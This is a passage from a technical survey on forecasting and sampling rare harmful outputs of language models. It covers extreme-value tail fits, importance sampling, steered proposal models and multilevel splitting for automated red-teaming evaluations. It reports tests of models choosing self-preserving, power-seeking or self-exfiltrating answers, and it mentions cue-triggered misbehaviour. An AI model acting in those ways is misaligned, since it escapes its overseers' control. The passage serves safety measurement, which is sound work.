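4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

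On the original scale, the line implies that −log p falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹², and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The value of −log p has halved over a tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast is that it will keep halving:

| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
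| 100 | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 0.18 |

An evaluation with 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful output here, but a deployment with a million queries would probably include a query that produces harmful output about 18% of the time.

The theoretical case for this scale is weak. Jones and colleagues reason by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect ψ for the riskiest query to rise linearly with log n. Extreme value theory allows such a tail but doesn't require it, so the evidence for this linear relationship has to come from experiments.

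Assuming that ξ = 0 makes a forecast much more precise, but the added precision is justified only if the assumption is right. In the example with 400 exceedances, only the scale would be left to estimate, and the 95% interval for the chance of a score 8 logits above the cut-off would run from about 1.5 to 11 in 10 million.

Jones and colleagues use the line to calculate all three of their risk measures. The worst-query risk for n queries is the forecast value of p at S = 1/n. The behaviour frequency is 1/n for the n at which the forecast reaches the chosen level. For the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, from the evaluation data for ordinary queries and from the line for queries rarer than 1 in m.

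### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, up to 100,000 on each of 19 topics. For most tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a keyword within it. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets, used the evaluation sets to forecast results for the deployment sets, and compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the values of ψ, so the comparison tests whether fitting only the tail is better than fitting the whole distribution.

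They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions under about 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights or important information elsewhere. The errors below are average absolute differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

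| Forecast | Tail line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail line was more accurate than the log-normal baseline throughout, and its errors were safer. For dangerous information, it underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The accuracy gap was widest for behaviour frequency because a small error in the height of the tail produces a large error in the estimate of how often scores exceed a fixed level. The baseline's frequency forecasts were worse for larger evaluation sets, and the error rose from 3.3 for 100 queries to 4.0 for 1,000. One likely reason is that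 the researchers forecast only behaviours too rare to be expected in the evaluation set, so larger sets left only the rarer ones.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50, and the errors varied widely. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms (below 0.02 on average). Larger evaluation sets reduced the error from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, but hardly improved the baseline. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

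The tail line lost its advantage on absolute error in one test, which combined a model's answers to ten multiple-choice questions into a single measure. Its average absolute error was 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the baseline, although it remained slightly better on the logarithmic scale.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to the risk that matters, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword, instead of calculating the probability of a fixed text. The forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above it in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 three times out of four. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries and covered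 only topics on which none of 100 initial queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

The forecasts can also help developers doing automated red teaming choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the two differed by more than two orders of magnitude. Always choosing the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time.

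### Why the line can be too high or too low

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to reach the true tail. They give no uncertainty estimates. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations, although they expect the line to extend further. They did not test cases where the kind of query changed between evaluation and deployment. Most of their tests used the probability of a fixed text as a proxy. Angell and colleagues attribute that choice to the amount of compute sampling takes, and propose a way to estimate the probability of any harmful output with less compute.

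Jones and colleagues noticed a slight tendency to overestimate, which grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum trace such a bias to how the method places the ten points, with the highest of m scores treated as a 1-in-(m + 1) event. In a random sample, however, −log S for the top score averages about log m + 0.58, which corresponds to a 1-in-(1.8m) event. The tenth-highest score is placed almost correctly, so the fitted line predicts scores that rise too quickly with the number of queries. Different plotting positions can remove this bias, but not the noise from having only ten points.

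Two other errors depend on the model and the queries. The forecast is too low if the tail on the ψ scale is heavier than exponential, because the true scores curve above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter. The more dangerous error comes from a hidden mode. The line then describes only the common kinds of query, and no choice of cut-off or tail index can correct the error. The exceedance theorem still holds, but only for cut-offs so high that an evaluation set contains no scores above them.

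Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The difference from the earlier results may come from the queries, since Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from one or two instructions, which probably made them more uniform than prompts from thousands of real users.

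Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. A constraint discourages changes that make the model more predictable by making it riskier. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so it is most useful to a developer who can run one large evaluation and then needs many forecasts from small ones.

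## Sampling more harmful outputs instead of extrapolating

Every fitted tail depends on an assumption about outputs that nobody has seen. A developer who can run the model can instead sample in a way that makes harmful outputs more common, count them, and correct the count for the change in sampling. The correction can be exact because a language model assigns a computable probability to every text it could write. This approach requires no assumption about the shape of the tail and, unlike curve fitting, gives reviewers harmful outputs to read.

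### The cost of plain sampling and how to reduce it

Suppose the model produces a harmful output with probability R, and the developer draws n independent outputs. The relative standard error of the observed share of harmful outputs is √((1 − R)/(n·R)), so an error of 10% requires about 100/R outputs. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, that is 10 million outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a probability of one in a billion requires about 100 billion outputs.

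Importance sampling draws the outputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful outputs are more common. Let p(x) be the probability of output x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if x counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the output's weight. If the proposal makes a harmful text 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an output. The estimate is correct on average over repeated runs (unbiased) if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original model can.

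How far a single run strays from that average depends on two things, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula for the relative variance:

(1/n) · [(1 − a)/a + D/a]

Here a is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful. D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful outputs, and is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor. If a is 20% and D is zero, achieving a relative error of 10% takes 400 outputs, whatever R is. If D is 5, it takes 2,900.

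Sampling this way could ease the shortage of harmful outputs for measuring misses. A proposal that produces harmful outputs 20% of the time would yield the 299 needed for a 1% bound on the miss rate in about 1,500 draws, instead of about 30 million. Reviewers would have to label every draw, including those with low scores, and the simple bound would hold only if the weights were nearly equal.

The same correction works when reviewers label a sample of logged traffic. If they select each output with a probability g(s) that rises with its score s, each harmful output they find counts as 1/g(s) outputs. But a harmful output that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000, so a single low-scoring one can dominate the estimate.

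### Splitting by score levels

Multilevel splitting uses the classifier's score as a guide. For rising levels t₁ to t_K, the probability of reaching the top one is a product:

P(S ≥ t_K) = P(S ≥ t₁) · P(S ≥ t₂ | S ≥ t₁) · … · P(S ≥ t_K | S ≥ t_K₋₁)

If each factor is one tenth, five levels reach a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the developer can estimate each factor by counting:

1. Generate n outputs, score them, and set the first level so that about a tenth of them reach it.
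2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are n outputs again.
3. Change the copies at random, in a way that preserves the original model's distribution, but reject any change that takes the score below the level.
4. Set the next level and repeat.

If the outputs at every level were independent, a relative error of 10% would take about 4,500 outputs per level, or 22,500 in total instead of 10 million. Real runs need more, because copies resemble the outputs they were copied from. Yang and colleagues mention that Webb and others had earlier used adaptive splitting to estimate how often image models violate safety thresholds.

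Splitting works well only if the score rises gradually as outputs get closer to being harmful. If a classifier gives refusals a score near 0.01, harmful answers a score near 0.99 and almost nothing a score in between, splitting has no intermediate levels to use. Saturation causes the same problem at the top of the scale.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared sampling with extrapolation on events whose probabilities they could measure by brute force. Their models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was one particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. The randomness came from the inputs, which they drew from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token independent of the others.

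They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution, and usually selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 model calls. With so few calls, plain sampling would almost never produce a target token.

Two of the methods were importance samplers that favoured inputs likely to raise the target token's logit. One adjusted each input position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

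The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is more elaborate:

1. Record the activations from which the model calculates its logits, for n random inputs.
2. Split each set of activations into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated across inputs.
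3. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Report the share of these that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method doesn't assume a particular curve, but it does assume that the two uncorrelated pieces are independent.

Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into factors, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

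| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling had the lowest error at every size, and the normal curve was only slightly more accurate than a constant guess. The paper's main measure of error, which penalises underestimates more heavily, gives the same ranking. Larger samples improved Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its error levelled off above that of importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption was wrong.

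However, these figures overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer facing an unknown risk wouldn't have. The setting was also artificial, as they acknowledge, because the harms that matter usually involve long outputs rather than a single token.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling only works if it finds some inputs that cause the event. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only when it recognises a particular cue could present a similar difficulty.

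### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of one query at a time. They sample from a proposal model, which is the original model with its activations altered so that it refuses less often. To keep the proposal close to the original, they blend the two models' probabilities at each token and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens.

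Both adjustments limit the weights. If the original model makes up a share α of the blend, each token multiplies the output's weight by at most 1/α, and tokens after the handover leave it unchanged. With α = 0.5 and a handover after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024. Without a handover, the limit for a 100-token output would be about 10³⁰.

Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but these are less like those the original model would write, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore try many settings on a tenth of the queries and choose the one that gives the highest average log-probability to the harmful outputs, after reweighting them to the original model. This setting had a lower error than the alternatives for every model they tested.

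On the StrongREJECT queries, estimates from 1,000 proposal outputs mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Angell and colleagues report savings of 10 to 20 times overall, and say 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated rates of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

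The evidence is much weaker for smaller probabilities. The lowest nonzero rate that can be measured with 10,000 plain samples is 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any query with no harmful outputs among its plain samples. Even when 10 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Their estimate for one query to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by plain sampling.

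An experiment with reworded queries provides some indirect support. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 25 neutral rewordings of each query and found that the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimate from about 1 in a million to 19%. They then took a subset of 100 queries and drew 100 plain outputs per query from Llama-3.1-8B. The original wordings produced at least one harmful output for 11% of the queries, and the rewordings with the highest estimates did so for 61%. The high estimates were therefore informative, but the experiment doesn't validate the tiny ones.

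Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst query in a deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They took F directly from the data, without fitting a tail. Predictions from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings matched the other 70% well, but this was an easy test because a random split puts rewordings of the same query in both groups.

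The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest estimate in the evaluation, so better sampling of *outputs* removes only part of the need to extrapolate. Importance sampling over queries would require knowing how likely users are to send each one, and we don't have these probabilities for real traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the input distribution, but the accuracy of the result would then depend on how well that model represents users.

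### Other samplers from 2026

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a proposal. They start many outputs with equal weights and pause at checkpoints to sort the partial outputs into groups. To continue about the same number from each group, they copy partial outputs in small groups, splitting the weight among the copies, and drop some from crowded groups, giving the remaining ones more weight. The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that count as harmful, and it is unbiased however the developer forms the groups.

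Each group should contain partial outputs with similar chances of ending in harm. The classifier's score predicts those chances poorly early on, when there is little text to judge, so Liu and colleagues group by the model's internal activations at first and switch to the score later. On a story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed 2.16 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Grouping by score alone gave a gain of 0.38, so it needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling. Other splitting methods that rely on a classifier trained on complete texts may have the same problem.

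Yang and colleagues build their proposal by adjusting the model's weights. Before any harmful output has appeared, they guide the training with a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. They also penalise the proposal for drifting too far from the original model. They then compute the final estimate from fresh outputs, using the usual reweighting formula.

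Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether a chosen token appears anywhere in the output. They could calculate reference values for these events to within about 1%, because each plain output gives the token's probability at every step, even if the token never appears. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the gain over plain sampling was on average more than 800-fold, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. But the surrogate in these tests was the log-probability of the token that defined the event. Such a direct signal is rarely available for a harm classifier, and in preliminary tests they found that errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less well.

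Dorman and others presented a framework at ICML 2026 that changes complete outputs step by step, favouring changes that raise a score. It varies how strongly it favours them and combines the results. Dorman's team tested it on the readability of children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

| Method | Means of finding harmful outputs | Reported result |
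|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Steered activations | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, at around 1 in 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Copies of promising partial outputs | At most 2.16 times fewer samples, at about 1 in 80,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Adjusted weights | Over 800 times more efficient, below 1 in 10 million |
| Dorman and others | Step-by-step changes to outputs | No hits below about 1 in 100,000 in the test by Yang and colleagues |

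These gains are not directly comparable, because plain sampling takes more compute as events become rarer. A sampler that always used the same amount of compute would have a gain 10,000 times larger for events with a probability of 1 in a billion than for those with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues ran the steering method on their own story prompt, with the same number of samples (14,336). Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with 2.0 for the best weighted ensemble. Plain sampling would have had about 2.9, so steering did worse than plain sampling by this measure. That conflicts with the savings Angell and colleagues found, perhaps because Liu and colleagues used a much smaller model or a less well-tuned proposal. They also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to a reference value, but that value is based on only about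 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%, so small differences in this ranking mean little.

Weighted ensembles have the clearest advantage when the developer changes the threshold after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the score that counted as toxic and reused the existing samples. The lower threshold made the event nearly seven times as common. The steering estimate was 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on the original event, while the weighted ensemble estimates were within about 14% of the reference.

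### Confident underestimates

The most serious objection to importance sampling is that the estimate can appear precise even when the proposal misses a whole kind of harm. Suppose the model produces one kind of harmful output with probability 1 in a million and another with probability 9 in a million. The proposal produces the first kind 30% of the time and the second only once in 100 million draws. A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly contain about 300 harmful outputs, all of the first kind. The estimate will be about 1 in a million, when the true rate is 10 in a million, with an apparent relative error of 5%.

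The estimator is still unbiased, but this helps little because rare, extreme overestimates are what balance all the underestimates. About once in 100,000 runs, an output of the second kind appears with a weight of 900, and the estimate jumps to 90%.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where the wᵢ are the weights. It falls when a few weights dominate. Yang and colleagues use it during training to adjust their penalty, but acknowledge that it can't show that the proposal covers harmful outputs nobody has observed. In the example, if the 300 harmful outputs have equal weights, their effective sample size is 300, the maximum possible. Blending in the original model guarantees that the proposal *can* produce every kind of harm, but the proposal in the example could already do that.

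Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a broad surrogate that favours all important kinds of harm, even if it also favours some harmless outputs. Harmless outputs only waste samples, while overlooking a kind of harm can make the estimate badly wrong. For the same reason, the classifier under test should not guide the search when the aim is to measure the harmful outputs it misses.

Plain sampling remains the best independent check where it is feasible. In the example, a million plain outputs would contain about ten harmful ones, mostly of the overlooked kind. For rarer events, a developer can compare estimates from proposals built in different ways. If the estimates disagree, there is a problem with at least one of them, but they may also agree because the proposals all miss the same harmful outputs.

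Reweighting also doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, which Angell and colleagues list as a possible source of error. When harmful outputs are rarer than false alarms, even a perfect sampler will measure mostly false alarms.

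## Whether the tails of real scores are regular enough to extrapolate

Even with importance sampling, forecasts about rare queries require extrapolation, and a fitted tail is accurate only if scores beyond the data follow the same pattern as the highest observed scores. Two papers from 2026 tested this on language models. One checked the quality of generalized Pareto fits, and the other compared forecasts with results from larger samples.

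### Four models and five checks

Zhou asked whether two language models can have tails of different shapes when their toxicity scores have the same mean and the same tail mean, the average of the scores above the 90th percentile. The tail mean is the same quantity as the conditional value-at-risk that Chen and colleagues control. Nitsure and others argued in 2024 for ranking language models by tail measures like this one, because rankings based on average performance can make a risky model look better than it is.

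The tail index ξ could add information because tails with the same average exceedance can differ greatly further out. When exceedances follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, their average size is σ/(1 − ξ). This average is 1 logit both when σ = 1 and ξ = 0 and when σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.2. But the chance that an exceedance is larger than 10 logits is 1 in 22,000 in the first case and 1 in 525 in the second.

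Four open models took part: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the completions. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

1. The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within 0.10 logits of zero.
2. The 95% interval for the difference in tail means lies within 0.20 logits of zero.
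3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson-Darling test, which compares the observed and fitted distributions with extra weight on the extremes, does not reject the generalized Pareto fit at the 5% level.
5. The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the cut-off moves by two percentage points in either direction.

The two tail indices also had to differ by more than 0.10, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. None of the six pairs met all these conditions. Three results looked like discoveries at first but turned out not to be, and the reasons matter to anyone who fits a tail to classifier scores.

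### A gap that disappeared with more data

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen with the same model after adding random noise to its input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token inside the model). The estimated tail index ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916. Both pilot fits had passed the Anderson-Darling test, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of ξ.

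The pilot used the top 5% of scores, or 100 exceedances per condition. With n exceedances on each side, the standard error of the difference between two tail indices is about (1 + ξ) · √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap Δ at the 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

For tails with ξ near 0, this gives the earlier figure of 1,570 exceedances per model for a gap of 0.10. A gap of 0.20 requires about 393, and a gap of 0.05 requires 6,280. If ξ is near 0.9, as it appeared to be in the pilot, a gap of 0.10 requires about 5,700.

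Zhou presents the pilot as a result that a naive analyst would have published. Only a quite careless analyst would have done so, because the gap was about 1.1 standard errors and the two 95% intervals (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33) overlapped for about half their length.

### Why probabilities give the wrong tail

A more instructive error came from fitting the tail to probabilities instead of logits. On probabilities, all four models seemed to have extremely heavy tails. On logits, the tails were light:

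| Model | ξ on probabilities, top 5% | p-value of fit | ξ on logits, top 1% | p-value of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The Anderson-Darling test rejected three of the four fits to probabilities. Qwen's fit passed, but its tail index ξ was impossibly high for scores that cannot exceed 1. Zhou attributes these results to the upper limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an upper limit lowers ξ.

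The high values come from the shape of the sigmoid function. Far below 1, a score s is almost equal to e^z, where z is its logit. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, so that P(logit > z) = C · e^(−z/σ) for some constant C. Replacing z with log x gives

P(score > x) ≈ C · x^(−1/σ)

This is a power law with tail index σ. An exponential tail with a scale of 1 logit therefore looks like a very heavy tail with ξ = 1. Most of the toxicity scores were tiny (Qwen's averaged 0.0027 in the pilot), so the top 5% included many scores for which this approximation is good. The values between 0.9 and 1.2 were probably rough estimates of the scale of the logit tail and contain little information about its shape.

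The error matters most when a developer extrapolates. Suppose the top 5% of scores start at 0.01 and the logits above that point are exponential with a scale of 1. The table compares the true probabilities with those of the power law that fits the lower part of the tail:

| Score | True share above it | Power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45% | 0.50% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.051% | 0.10% | 2 |
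| 0.9 | 0.0056% | 0.056% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.00051% | 0.051% | 99 |

The correct threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is a score of 0.98, or a logit of 3.9. The power law gives a threshold of 50, but scores cannot exceed 1.

When s is close to 1, 1 − s is almost equal to e^(−z), and the same exponential logits instead give a tail index of −σ. One regular tail can therefore look heavy at a low cut-off and sharply limited at a high one. Mistral-Nemo's scores roughly followed this pattern, with ξ at 1.21 for the top 5% of probabilities and −1.01 for the top 1%, where 14% of the exceedances scored above 0.9. A tail index of −1 means that scores are spread evenly up to a limit.

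Switching to logits is an easy fix for a classifier that ends in a sigmoid function, but it only works if the software keeps enough digits and the classifier separates very toxic texts from moderately toxic ones. If the classifier gives them all a logit of about 5, no transformation of the scores can tell them apart.

Another fix is to keep the original scale and forbid positive values of ξ. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which uses extreme value theory to evaluate search engines, does this because its scores have an upper limit. That reasoning is correct, but capping ξ at zero can make the fitted tail far too light. In the example above, the best-fitting exponential curve on the probability scale puts the chance of a score above 0.5 at about 7 in 100 million, when the true chance is 5 in 10,000. The logit scale is safer for harm classifiers whose typical benign score is close to zero.

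### One significant cut-off out of five

After switching to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five cut-offs, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping intervals and passed every check except stability. No pair qualified at any other cut-off. An analyst who had tried only the top 3% would have reported a difference in tail shape.

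When Zhou moved the cut-off from the top 30% to the top 1.5%, the estimates of ξ for a single model had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, about as large as the supposed difference between the two models. Some of this variation is bias rather than noise, because the top 30% includes scores well outside the tail. But a developer who picks one cut-off cannot tell which estimate to believe.

The stability check correctly rejected the pair, though the published numbers support the rejection less clearly than Zhou suggests. According to the text, Qwen's estimate at the top 3% differed by more than 0.05 from its estimates at both the top 5% and the top 1%. But the reported values at the top 3% and top 1% are 0.008 and −0.004, which differ by only 0.012, so the failure must have come from the difference between the top 3% and top 5%.

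### How strong the negative result is

The final comparison used the top 1% of logits, which fails the paper's own rules. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is 300 exceedances, below the minimum of 500. The stability check can't be completed either, because it requires a cut-off two percentage points above the 99th percentile. Zhou had planned to use the top 5% of probabilities and chose the top 1% of logits afterwards, because it was the only cut-off at which all four models passed the Anderson-Darling test. Zhou acknowledges this and notes that no pair passed every check at any of the five cut-offs.

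With 300 exceedances per model, the sample-size formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 0.23 or larger. Only one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was similar enough in mean and tail mean to compare. The gap between them was 0.095, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.25. Doubling the tolerances for the mean and tail mean admitted two more pairs, neither with a gap above 0.10.

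Zhou acknowledges most of this and reads the result as a failure to detect a difference on the one available pair, not as evidence that no difference exists. Simulations with generalized Pareto data support this caution. The test declared a difference at most 4% of the time when the true gap was zero, but less than half the time when the gap was exactly 0.10, however large the sample.

None of this shows that the tails are too irregular to extrapolate. A developer who wants a threshold for one model doesn't need its tail index to differ from another model's. ξ was close to zero on logits for all four models, as it would be if the logits followed a normal or logistic distribution, and this is encouraging for setting such a threshold. Zhou also cites 2024 work by Kwa and others that found light tails in the scores of two reward models (models that rate outputs during training).

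But the fits are weak evidence that the pattern continues. The Anderson-Darling test accepted the fits for all four models only at the cut-off with the fewest scores. The tail may become regular at that point, or 300 scores may be too few to show that it doesn't. Even if the distribution family is right, ξ is uncertain. Qwen's 95% interval for it runs from −0.134 to 0.110, so with the fitted scale held constant, the threshold for 1 in 100,000 could be anywhere from 4.5 to 10.3 times that scale above the cut-off. Zhou also never used a fitted tail to predict scores outside the sample, which is the most important test for setting thresholds.

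### A score that no generalized Pareto curve fitted

To see whether the problems were specific to Detoxify, Zhou rescored the same completions by their average negative log-probability per token under Qwen. This score has no upper limit, so saturation could not affect it. The Anderson-Darling test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at the top 5%, 3% and 1% of scores, with p-values of 0.02 or lower.

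A likely reason is that the highest-scoring texts were of different kinds, each probably with its own distribution of scores. They included a stray end marker, a fragment of JavaScript in the middle of a newspaper article and a set of oddly worded instructions about fonts. A mixture like this can still have a regular tail if one kind eventually dominates, but an analyst would need much more data and a cut-off high enough to exclude the others. Zhou suggests using a scorer that targets one type of content, or a model with a separate tail for each type.

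A harm classifier applied to general chatbot traffic could easily have the same problem, since fiction, medical questions and code all produce false alarms for different reasons. Detoxify's logits may have looked regular partly because every output came from one narrow task, continuing a sentence.

### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum tested extrapolation directly by analysing the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which extend a straight line through the ten highest scores in an evaluation. The scores can be any continuous measure of how close an input comes to causing a failure. They split the error for the highest score in a deployment into three parts:

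error ≈ rank term + curvature term − hidden-mode term

A positive error means that the forecast is too high.

The rank term is the error that remains even when the tail is perfectly exponential. It combines the noise from having only ten points with the upward bias from how the method places them, which grows with the length of the extrapolation. The natural unit is the amount by which the score rises when inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer:

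| Deployment size relative to the evaluation | Average overestimate, in these units | Equivalent error in deployment size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.79 | 2.2 times too large |
| 100 times | 1.53 | 4.6 times too large |
| 1,000 times | 2.26 | 9.6 times too large |

A developer can remove this bias either by changing the plotting positions or by reading the line at a slightly less extreme point. Noise is a bigger problem. For an evaluation of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, the mean squared error on a perfectly exponential tail is 10.4 squared units, of which squared bias contributes only 1.0. A typical error is therefore about 3.2 units, as bad as misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. The corrections reduce the mean squared error to about 7. No forecast can avoid the 1.6 that comes from chance in which inputs the deployment contains.

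The curvature term covers the error from tails that aren't exponential, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. For normal and log-normal tails, this error becomes small relative to the rank term as evaluations grow, though Schwarzer and Niekum warn that it may still be large in evaluations of realistic size. For power-law tails and tails with an upper limit, it stays comparable to the rank term however large the evaluation is.

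The hidden-mode term can only make the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum call it the occupancy term, because it depends on whether the rare kind occupies a place in each sample.

### WildChat tails that bend in both directions

Applied to WildChat with a small Qwen model, the decomposition gives a picture of how real scores behave. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest of 50,000 scores from 5,000, using four measures: the length of the assistant's reply, its average surprise per token, the log-probability of harmful tokens, and Detoxify's toxicity score. If the tails had been exponential, the average overestimate would have been 0.79 units. They calculated the actual error in two ways, by drawing conversations with and without replacement:

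| Score | Error, with replacement | Error, without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 2.46 | 1.60 |
| Length of reply | 1.85 | 0.96 |
| Average surprise per token | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Harmful tokens | 0.35 | 0.06 |

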